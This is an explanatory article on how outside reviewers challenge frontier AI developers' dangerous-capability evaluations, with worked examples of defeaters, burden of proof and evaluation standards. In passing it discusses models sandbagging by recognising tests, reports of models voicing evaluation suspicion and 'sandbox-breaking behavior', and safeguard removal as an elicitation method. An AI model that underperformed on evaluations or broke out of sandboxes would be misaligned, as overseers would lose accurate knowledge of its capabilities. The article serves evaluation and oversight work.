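# How far outside reviewers must specify and justify challenges to dangerous-capability evaluations before an AI model's release

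## Evaluations before release and the people who review them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do. Before a company like Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases one, its staff test whether the model could help somebody cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and how far it could automate AI research itself. These tests are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations. The company uses the results to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Outsiders such as nonprofit testing groups, government institutes, consultancies, regulators and bloggers check this argument and sometimes disagree with it. There is no settled answer to how much an outsider must then show before the company has to respond, and the question is hard to understand without some idea of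 how these evaluations work and where they go wrong.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's biology testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, is one example. Such testing begins with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, by what steps, and what currently stops them. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or no release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

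Evaluators use proxy tasks for CB-2 because testing for it directly, by having a model design a new weapon and checking whether the design works, would itself be dangerous. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders marked the teams' reports.

How well a model does on such tasks depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the name for that effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early account of testing by a government body, lists five methods:

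- writing better prompts
- adjusting settings, such as the one that governs how varied the model's output is
- fine-tuning, which means extra training on the subject of the test
- getting round the safeguards that make the model refuse
- scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work on its own earlier output

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the main scores. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same for rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a model can apparently save its users weeks of work and still leave them with a plan that experts expect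 to fail.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. This is a rule-out claim, a developer's claim that test results show a model is below a capability threshold. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. The AI Security Institute aims in its own work to define in advance which results count as above a threshold. A reviewer has good reason to want this, because without a number nobody can work out how wrong the test would have to be to change the conclusion.

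Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the decision to release one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards are looser.

Developers do not always claim that their models fall below dangerous-capability thresholds. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* says that Google's safety summary for its latest flagship "cannot rule out various thresholds". OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November 2026. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. OpenAI still released it, with what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet. Once a developer concedes that a model may have crossed a threshold,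 the argument moves to whether the safeguards are good enough. Doubts about the evaluation matter most where a developer has ruled out a dangerous capability, because the low result is then the basis for lighter precautions.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It connects all this evidence to the decision through a chain of claims, each with its support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to being one. Its section on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) makes eight numbered claims, and the first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation listed at the end of that section is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

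### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model that answers hard virology questions correctly is able to answer them, but lack of ability is only one of several possible reasons for wrong answers.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluation may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than people will give it after release. The AI Security Institute conceded early on that its own methods had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out the capabilities that a well-motivated user might. Elicitation has presumably improved since, but users will still have more time and more ideas after release than testers had before it.

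Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models on biology, found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on its Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert baseline is 21.6% (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). That score excludes the questions the model refused, and OpenAI also gave SecureBio a variant with no biological safeguards. A tester who had only the public version and counted refusals as wrong answers could easily have concluded that the model was much less capable.

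A model may also perform below its ability because it recognises the test, which is one form of sandbagging. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that both versions of the new Claude more often voiced suspicion of being under evaluation than any other recent Claude model did. Such suspicion makes sandbagging harder to rule out, though it doesn't show that sandbagging occurred.

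When a test shows no dangerous capability although the model has it, the result is a false negative. Some invented figures show how much the rate of false negatives matters. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold, and that a model below the threshold never passes. A pass then settles the matter. What a failure tells us depends on how often the test misses a capable model:

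- If it misses 40% of them, the chance that the model is above the threshold after a failure is (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%.
- If it misses only 5%, the chance falls to about 1%.

So two developers can report the same low score and be entitled to very different levels of confidence in it, depending on how often their tests miss a dangerous capability. Nobody has measured that rate. The AI Security Institute treats it as an open question whether its quick automated tests produce false negatives. Under its tiered system, a worrying result in those tests triggers slower, more thorough ones, so a false negative at the start can end the inquiry.

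High scores can mislead too. A score comes out too high if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test, and SecureBio has had to build a second version of its virology test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Ziosi and colleagues also stress that a capability is not the same as a risk, since making a weapon takes more than doing well on virology questions. These errors push a developer towards too much caution, but an error in a low score pushes it towards too little, and the developer has a commercial reason not to look for that error.

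### What outsiders do

Outside work on evaluations comes in four main kinds, and they catch different mistakes.

Outside reviewers can run their own tests, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work autonomously, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Independent tests can find things the developer never thought to look for. But when an outsider's result differs from the developer's, it may be unclear whether the model or the method explains the difference.

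Repeating the developer's own tests avoids that problem. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends this especially for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repetition can expose coding errors, biased scoring and sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. Outside reviewers need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits they often cannot get. The report names METR and Apollo Research as examples of organisations that bring their own methods, but gives no example of one that repeats a developer's tests.

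Other reviewers read the evaluations instead of running tests, and ask whether the tasks measure what the developer says they do and whether the conclusion follows from the results. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" as a common flaw, which is roughly the low-score problem. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for weaknesses in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

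Outsiders can do this kind of review without special access if the developer has published enough. The blogger thezvi, for example, disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 does not trigger the company's threat model for accelerated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI speeds up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate concerns a different internal model, so the objection depends on the two models having similar abilities. The blogger says they do, but has no way to check.

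The last kind of work is auditing procedures, which means checking whether the company follows its own rules, who sees the results, and what happens when they are bad. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready. Commercial firms have also entered this field. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its products.

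The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts the field into three functions, based on what the work does for the developer. *Confirmation* checks the developer's own evaluation, whether by repeating tests or reviewing the argument. *Robustness* examines the same safety claims by different methods, including deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. *Supplementation* provides the developer's team with expertise or extra staff. The scheme leaves out regulatory compliance and most auditing of procedures. Supplementation is hardly review, because a biologist who helps a company write its test is in a poor position to object to it afterwards.

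Nearly all of this review happens by agreement with the developers. METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Accenture have no authority over the companies they assess, and the AI Security Institute describes itself as working with developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The European Commission's AI Office is the exception among the reviewers named here. It can demand information, and since August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

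### "The model was under-elicited"

Suppose a developer announces that a score of 60% will mark the threshold for a dangerous capability, then tests a new model on 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. The model scores 45%, and the developer claims to have ruled the capability out. An outside reviewer reads the report and objects that the model was under-elicited, meaning that the tests did not bring out its full ability. The developer asks how it was under-elicited and by how much.

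The reviewer can probably identify how the test differed from real use. The developer gave the model one attempt at each question and no way to search the literature, whereas real users could try repeatedly and search. It is harder to show that these differences would change the conclusion. The margin is 15 points, so the rule-out claim would survive if extra attempts and a search tool added 5 points, but not if they added 20. Measuring the gain requires running the test again, and the reviewer may have neither the questions nor the time. NPR reports that SecureBio got four working days before an earlier OpenAI release. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

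If the developer may ignore the remark, a correct objection can fail only because the reviewer lacked access that the developer controls. The developer might have needed only an afternoon to rerun the test. Without a rerun, the score stays at 45%, and if it was a false negative, users will be the first to discover it. The developer also learns that showing reviewers less makes their objections less precise and easier to dismiss.

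If a reviewer could stop a release just by saying that further testing might reveal a dangerous capability, the developer could never finish answering, because this is true of practically every evaluation. There is always another prompt, tool or week of fine-tuning to try. The reviewer would never have to risk being wrong. A reviewer who had noticed a real fault, such as a broken tool that made the model fail a third of the questions, could not make that objection count for more than a routine one. And since most reviewers are invited, developers would presumably start inviting the ones who object least.

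SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra are an example of a well-specified objection. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio could name the test, the variant, the rate and the comparison, and it needed no legal powers. However, it was reporting behaviour it had observed, whereas a reviewer who alleges under-elicitation is claiming that the model has an ability no one has yet seen. That reviewer could prove the claim completely only by doing the elicitation that the developer left out.

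## Who must prove what, and how much a challenge has to show

The burden of proof determines who loses when a question stays open. Suppose that by the planned release date, nobody has shown that the model is above a capability threshold or convincingly shown that it is below one. The reviewer bears the burden if the developer may still release the model with light precautions, and the developer bears it if it has to keep testing or add safeguards. Low scores leave the question open so often that this rule could decide many releases.

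### The case for putting the burden on the developer

Some evaluators have assumed that a model is safe to release unless they find something wrong with it. Critics say this is backwards, citing the stakes, the weakness of the tests and the developer's advantages.

Some argue that the developer should have to produce evidence that its model is safe, and that a government body, or one the government approves, should review that evidence. They give three reasons. Holding back a safe model deprives society of some years of benefit at most, while releasing a sufficiently dangerous one could do permanent damage. Nobody knows whether evaluation methods will ever become reliable enough to catch nearly every dangerous capability, so an evaluation that finds none is only weak evidence that the model is safe. And the developer has more money, staff and computing power than any outside group, knows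 its own model better, and collects the profits from the release.

How much weight the stakes deserve depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and people disagree enormously about that. The point about the developer's advantages doesn't depend on that likelihood. Even someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept that a developer able to answer a question in an afternoon should do so, rather than leave it to an outsider who would need a month and the developer's permission. The idea is also familiar from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition on which a safety case has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and whoever writes the case has to meet those requirements.

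Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, turn this general idea into a list of things to prove. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. When a model fails its proxy tasks, the developer infers that it is probably safe to deploy. That inference needs at least three assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend:

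- The threat modelling was comprehensive. The developer has considered every route to harm that the model could open up, including routes that would not occur to the testers.
- The proxy tasks are valid. Success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is some other way to do the dangerous task, failing the proxy proves little.
- The elicitation was adequate. Otherwise the low score may be a false negative.

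Claims that testers have drawn out enough of a model's abilities are easier to defend for some threats than for others. To assess misuse by people, testers only have to do better than the attackers would. The developer can help by giving testers a version without safety training and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. When the threat is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have done that.

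They list seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. Developers have to assume, for example, that some milder warning ability will appear before the dangerous one, that the gap between them is wide enough for testers to notice the warning in time, and that they are tracking everything that makes models stronger. These assumptions apply whenever a developer relies on tests of an earlier model instead of testing the new one.

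Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, except for details that would help attackers. Regulators would also have outside experts assess the assumptions and their justifications. Development would have to stop if an evaluation revealed a serious danger or if the experts found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold "with very high probability".

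Under this proposal, a reviewer only has to say that a justification is missing or poor, and never has to find a dangerous capability. But Barnett and Thiergart also think developers currently can't justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop a great deal of development before any reviewer had found a particular fault. They may well accept that result. Anyone who doesn't has to say how good a justification must be and what a reviewer must show to call one inadequate.

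### The case for asking the challenger for specifics

The argument on the other side also starts from the premise that a low score proves little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example, now old, from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

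Any evaluation could miss some of what a model can do, so if a bare claim of under-elicitation were enough, it could hold up any release. The challenger should therefore have to say what is wrong with the specific evaluation being challenged.

This is a good argument against unlimited objections, but it doesn't show that the challenger must prove the model dangerous. Someone who doubted the 5% score could have made a specific objection without building Naptime, for instance by naming a tool that a human hacker would use and the model didn't have.

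Small doubts also add up, even in a sound argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse that had seven components. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the whole fragment. Reaching 95% for the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), which they expect developers would find very hard to achieve in practice. A developer who had to remove nearly all doubt from every step might never finish, however safe the model was.

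Putting the burden of proof on the developer also risks too much caution. The usual model for this approach is drug approval. In the United States, a pharmaceutical company has to do the research, report the risks and wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a drug. Some people who want the burden on AI developers still dislike this comparison because they think the FDA has often been too cautious and has kept safe, effective medicines from patients. They would rather copy aviation, where the public seldom complains of too much safety. One reply is that AI regulators will have the FDA's problem whichever model they choose. Critics also attack the FDA for approving some drugs too readily, and a regulator of AI models will presumably hear both complaints.

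Engineers in other fields also worry about too much caution. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) present a method for building and checking safety cases. They warn that excessive conservatism fills these cases with unnecessary evidence and can lead to the rejection of good systems.

Aviation, though, relies on an understanding of the design that AI developers lack. Catastrophic failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Manufacturers can meet the standard because they understand the design well enough to be confident, before final testing, that it has few critical faults or none. AI developers often don't know what a model can do until they test it, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, so they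 depend much more on test results and have less other evidence to fall back on when a reviewer finds a fault in those results.

The danger of over-caution seems to be mainly a reason to limit the harm that mistaken objections cause. When a regulator refuses a drug, patients go without it, but a challenge to a rule-out claim need not stop a release altogether. The developer can often rerun a test. It can also release the model with the safeguards it would use if the model were above the threshold. Anthropic did something similar when it put stronger safeguards on the publicly available version of its latest model.

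### A burden on the developer and a duty to answer

One can accept both arguments because they address different questions. The stakes and the developer's advantages bear on who should lose if a question stays open, while the argument about unlimited objections bears on what it takes to raise a question. This suggests a middle position in which the developer has to justify its claim overall, but the reviewer has to offer a sufficiently specific challenge. The developer must then answer that challenge or give up the claim.

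Criminal law has a similar arrangement. In England, a defendant who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it but doesn't have to prove it. The prosecution then has to disprove it.

Assurance 2.0 divides the work in roughly the same way. Developers build the system and the argument that it is safe. Assessors review that argument without redoing the developers' work, though they can commission their own analyses. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which applies the method to a frontier model, likewise makes the developer responsible for defining the harm it claims to rule out.

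Under Assurance 2.0, anyone checking a case can attach a doubt to any step, and the doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The step and every claim that depends on it then count as unsupported until somebody investigates. The investigator either dismisses the doubt or refines it into a defeater, a more specific statement of what is wrong. If the defeater is true, the developers have to revise the argument and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and openly accept it as a remaining risk.

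Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly for developers. While a team is still drafting its case, a vague doubt adds little more than a red oval to a diagram. Just before a release, the same rule would let any outsider leave the developer's main claim unsupported by raising a one-sentence doubt. So outside review also needs a rule about how specific a doubt has to be, and the specificity required depends partly on which part of the argument the doubt attacks.

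### Three kinds of defeater

In an invented example, a developer tests whether its model can break into company networks without human help. It builds 40 simulated networks and announces a capability threshold of 20 successful break-ins. The model then gets one attempt at each network and breaks into 12, so the developer claims that the model is below the threshold.

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, sorts defeaters by what they attack:

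- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a reviewer gets the same model to break into 23 of the 40 networks.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unsound. For example, the software that passed information back to the model was faulty, so the score of 12 partly reflects the fault.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even from sound evidence. For example, the score of 12 is accurate, but every simulated network had the latest security updates, while many real companies run old software.

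Not all writers use these labels the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), for example, also apply "undercutting" to inadequate evidence. A reviewer does better to identify the faulty part of the argument than to rely on the label.

A reviewer has to show that the model is above the threshold only when raising a rebutting defeater. That takes evidence of the ability, which in practice usually means getting the model to display it. With an undermining or undercutting defeater, the reviewer claims only that the developer hasn't shown the model to be below the threshold. For example, if faulty software would make both strong and weak models fail, the reviewer can document the fault without establishing which kind of model this is.

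Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that a defeater need not assert that the claim it attacks is false. When such a defeater succeeds, their method marks the claim as unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

A little arithmetic shows how much damage a reviewer can do in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by whether it discriminates between a claim and its opposite, and one measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

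(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here c is the claim that the model is below the threshold, and e is the low score. P(e | c) is the probability of a low score if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if it is false. Suppose a model below the threshold always gets a low score, so P(e | c) is 1. If a model above the threshold would get a low score only 5% of the time, the measure is 0.95 / 1.05, or about 0.90. If the faulty software raises that 5% to 80%, the measure falls to 0.2 / 1.8, or about 0.11. The reviewer who finds the fault has removed most of the score's value as evidence without claiming anything about what this model can do. Nobody will know these probabilities exactly, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high" to numbers.

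### Which doubts count

Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is good enough when "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". A doubt therefore counts if it is credible and could change the conclusion. Developers don't have to eliminate every doubt, but they must know which ones remain and have made a conscious decision about each. Bloomfield and Rushby also use this test to decide when developers and assessors can stop, which partly addresses the worry about endless objections.

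In the cyber evaluation, a challenge based on a misspelt instruction for one network fails the test because correcting the instruction could raise the score from 12 to 13 at most, and the threshold is 20. The suggestion that some unknown prompt would double the score also fails. Doubling the score would change the conclusion, but nobody has given a reason to expect that such a prompt exists.

Better scaffolding raised a score from 5% to 71% in Naptime, which gives reviewers some reason to suspect that any model could have a large hidden gain. Because this concern applies equally to all evaluations, it supports requiring every developer to leave a wide margin below the threshold, but it doesn't give grounds for reopening this evaluation in particular.

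Doubts that each fail the test may still pass it when combined. Bloomfield and Rushby call a remaining doubt *minor* if it is below the level of concern by itself but many like it might not be. For example, ten such doubts could be acceptable even if a hundred would not be. In the cyber evaluation the margin is eight break-ins, so eight unrelated faults that each prevented one success would eliminate it. A developer who dismisses each fault as too small to matter can therefore reach a false conclusion.

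The word "credible" leaves a lot to judgement, and the developer has an interest in judging strictly. Bloomfield and Rushby partly deal with this by requiring whoever sets a doubt aside to show that the chance of being wrong, combined with the worst consequences, is acceptably small. A doubt therefore needs less support to count as credible when the possible harm is greater. A 2% chance that a fault has hidden a dangerous capability might be tolerable if the capability is defacing websites, but probably not if it is shutting down hospitals.

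### Five degrees of specification

Reviewers may have pinned down a great deal about a gap or almost nothing. The following scale is this reference's own and not an established standard:

1. a general doubt
2. a named omission
3. a named flaw, with a reason why it would hide capability
4. a test that would settle the matter
5. a demonstrated higher capability

The scale measures how specific a challenge is. It doesn't measure how serious the gap is for the developer's conclusion, which METR rates with severity grades.

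The reviewer of the cyber evaluation raises a general doubt by writing only that the model was probably under-elicited. The developer can fairly reply by pointing to the section of its report that describes the elicitation, and doesn't have to run a new test. If the report has no such section, the developer should add one, because it carries the overall burden of proof and should have included the section anyway.

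A reviewer might name a specific omission, such as that the developer reports one attempt per network and no results for repeated attempts. The developer should then say whether it tried repeated attempts and what happened, or why it didn't try them. It might argue that a single attempt is realistic because a failed break-in would alert the defenders. If it has no good reason, it should state the limitation alongside the claim. Insisting on a full rerun would be premature, because the reviewer has not yet given a reason to think repeated attempts would add eight successes, though the developer may find a rerun easier than defending the omission.

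Now suppose the reviewer reads the logs and finds that the testing software cut off the output of every command after 200 lines. In 10 of the 28 failures, the missing lines identified the machine through which the model could have got in. This explains how a capable model could have failed. If the model had succeeded at those 10 networks, its score would have been 22. The doubt could change the conclusion, and it is credible because anyone can check it in the logs.

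The developer must now address the flaw. It might find in the logs that the model had already identified the machines another way, in which case the missing lines did no harm. Otherwise it should fix the software and test again, or withdraw the rule-out claim. It can't fairly object that the reviewer hasn't shown the model to be capable, because the reviewer never said it was. The reviewer has to write down the reasoning as well as the flaw, so that the developer can try to refute it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) notes that current documentation gives little structured support for recording the rationale behind defeaters, which makes them hard to review.

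A reviewer can also propose a test that would settle the matter, such as rerunning all 40 networks with complete output while keeping every other limit and the original threshold of 20. The rerun should include all 40 because rerunning only the 28 failures would give the model a second chance only on the networks it had failed, and its score would probably rise even if the missing lines had made no difference.

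When a reviewer proposes such a test, the developer should run it before relying on its own claim, suggest a better one, or explain why the result wouldn't settle anything. If the developer objects to the cost, it should give figures. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize defeaters by how likely each is to hold, how much it would damage the case and how much work it would take to resolve. By those criteria, a one-day rerun that could overturn the main conclusion would rank near the top. The reviewer should accept the result too. If the new score is 13, the reviewer should drop this objection and not raise it again in vaguer words, even though 13 doesn't prove that the model has no hidden ability.

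Finally, a reviewer with access to the model might repair the software, run the 40 networks and get 23 break-ins. This would demonstrate a higher capability and make the developer's claim false by its own threshold. The developer should then withdraw the claim and take the precautions it has promised for models above the threshold, unless it can find a mistake in the reviewer's run, such as instructions that gave away a password. It can reasonably ask for the reviewer's logs to check. But the reviewer doesn't have to explain why the developer's score was lower, or find anything else wrong with the evaluation. As Bloomfield and Rushby remark about cases built to refute a safety claim, one strong defeater is enough. However, if every challenge had to show this much, a developer could protect any rule-out claim by refusing reviewers access to the model.

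## Choosing the standard by which an evaluation is judged

In the invented cyber evaluation above, the testing software cut off output that the model needed. A reviewer can show that this is a fault without citing a published standard, but most objections are less obvious. For example, allowing only one attempt per question is a fault only if testers ought to allow more, and the developer can reply that one attempt is normal. A reviewer who can cite a standard that the developer has already accepted can skip that argument and discuss whether the evaluation met the standard.

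Reviewers can choose among several standards, which cover different kinds of failing. A developer can carry out an evaluation well but report it badly, report a poor evaluation in full, or draw the wrong conclusion from a good one. People often confuse these failings, and a reviewer who does so may get the wrong remedy. If the argument is flawed but the reviewer complains about missing details, the developer will add details and leave the argument unchanged.

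### Was the evaluation reported fully?

A reviewer can check the reporting with nothing but the report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for this, much like the reporting guidelines for clinical trials in medicine. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, for chemical and biological abilities. The criteria fall into six groups:

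- *Threat relevance*: which capability and threat the test concerns, which results would rule the capability in or out, and an example question.
- *Construction and grading*: how many questions there are, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed.
- *Elicitation*: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out the model's ability.
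- *Performance*: the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- *Baseline*: how human experts did on the same test, or why the developer made no such comparison.
- *Interpretation*: the overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, predictions for the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Some of these details could help an attacker. The developer can show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

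A report *partially satisfies* a criterion if it contains everything the scoring guide lists as the minimum. It *satisfies* the criterion if it also contains all or most of what the guide lists for full credit.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied this scoring to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had also worked on STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently before the group settled disagreements, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Some of the checklist's 28 items are alternatives, since tests graded by people raise different questions from tests graded by a model, which is presumably why the results count only 23.

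Of those 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially satisfied by one or more reports, including eight that were fully satisfied. No report met the other seven, which included an example question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined figures suggest. OpenAI's report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a benchmark on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's.

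Some omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first version may have been too easy to show that o3 had improved on o1. OpenAI was hardly concealing this, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but a reader who saw the identical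 scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on the test.

These reports are old now, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. They also chose companies that were already among the most open. The study is therefore more useful for showing what reports leave out than for measuring current practice.

STREAM lets a reviewer object that specific information is missing, which the developer can often supply in an hour. It gives no grounds for objecting to the test itself. McCaslin and colleagues state that it covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or its conclusions, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test in detail.

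### Was it done well?

The most detailed official standard for carrying out an evaluation is Appendix 3 to the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

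Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that signatories must complete before release, though not to the lighter tests they run during development. It requires three kinds of rigour:

- *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free from flaws of method. A developer might show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of the logs, and precautions to keep test questions out of the training data.
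- *External validity* means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world.
- *Reproducibility* means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

In the cyber evaluation, the truncated output is a failure of internal validity. If every simulated network is fully updated while real companies run old software, the problem is one of external validity.

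Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. It must also match the way signatories expect customers to use the model, including the tools they plan to provide. These requirements make under-elicitation much easier to specify. For example, a reviewer can point out that the developer's own product comes with web search and the test did not. The developer may still show that search makes no difference, but it can't dismiss the objection by saying that there is always something else testers could have tried.

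The *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers accept as best practice. So a developer can't answer an objection by showing that its competitors test their models the same way, and the reviewer should be able to name a better method that already exists. Such methods change quickly, and the experts who led the drafting want the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years. Their statement appears in the online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

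The rule has an exception. According to one of the Code's recitals (introductory passages that guide how to read the rest), appropriate measures will often require the state of the art "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means. Systemic risks are, roughly, the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. For example, a small model that does no better than guessing on school chemistry questions probably doesn't need a month of expert testing to show that it can't design a chemical weapon.

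A low score on a hard test is different, because poor elicitation can produce one, as Project Naptime showed. A developer who uses such a score to justify skipping better elicitation is assuming the result it would have checked. "Conclusively" is also a strict standard, and the elicitation rule in Appendix 3 has no such exception, so anyone who relies on the recital should expect to defend that choice. Signatories must keep track of their reasons for choosing their compliance methods and give those reasons to the AI Office if it asks.

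Appendix 3 also requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Signs of this include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years of relevant work. Teams also need enough computing power to repeat their runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The drafters consider a period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

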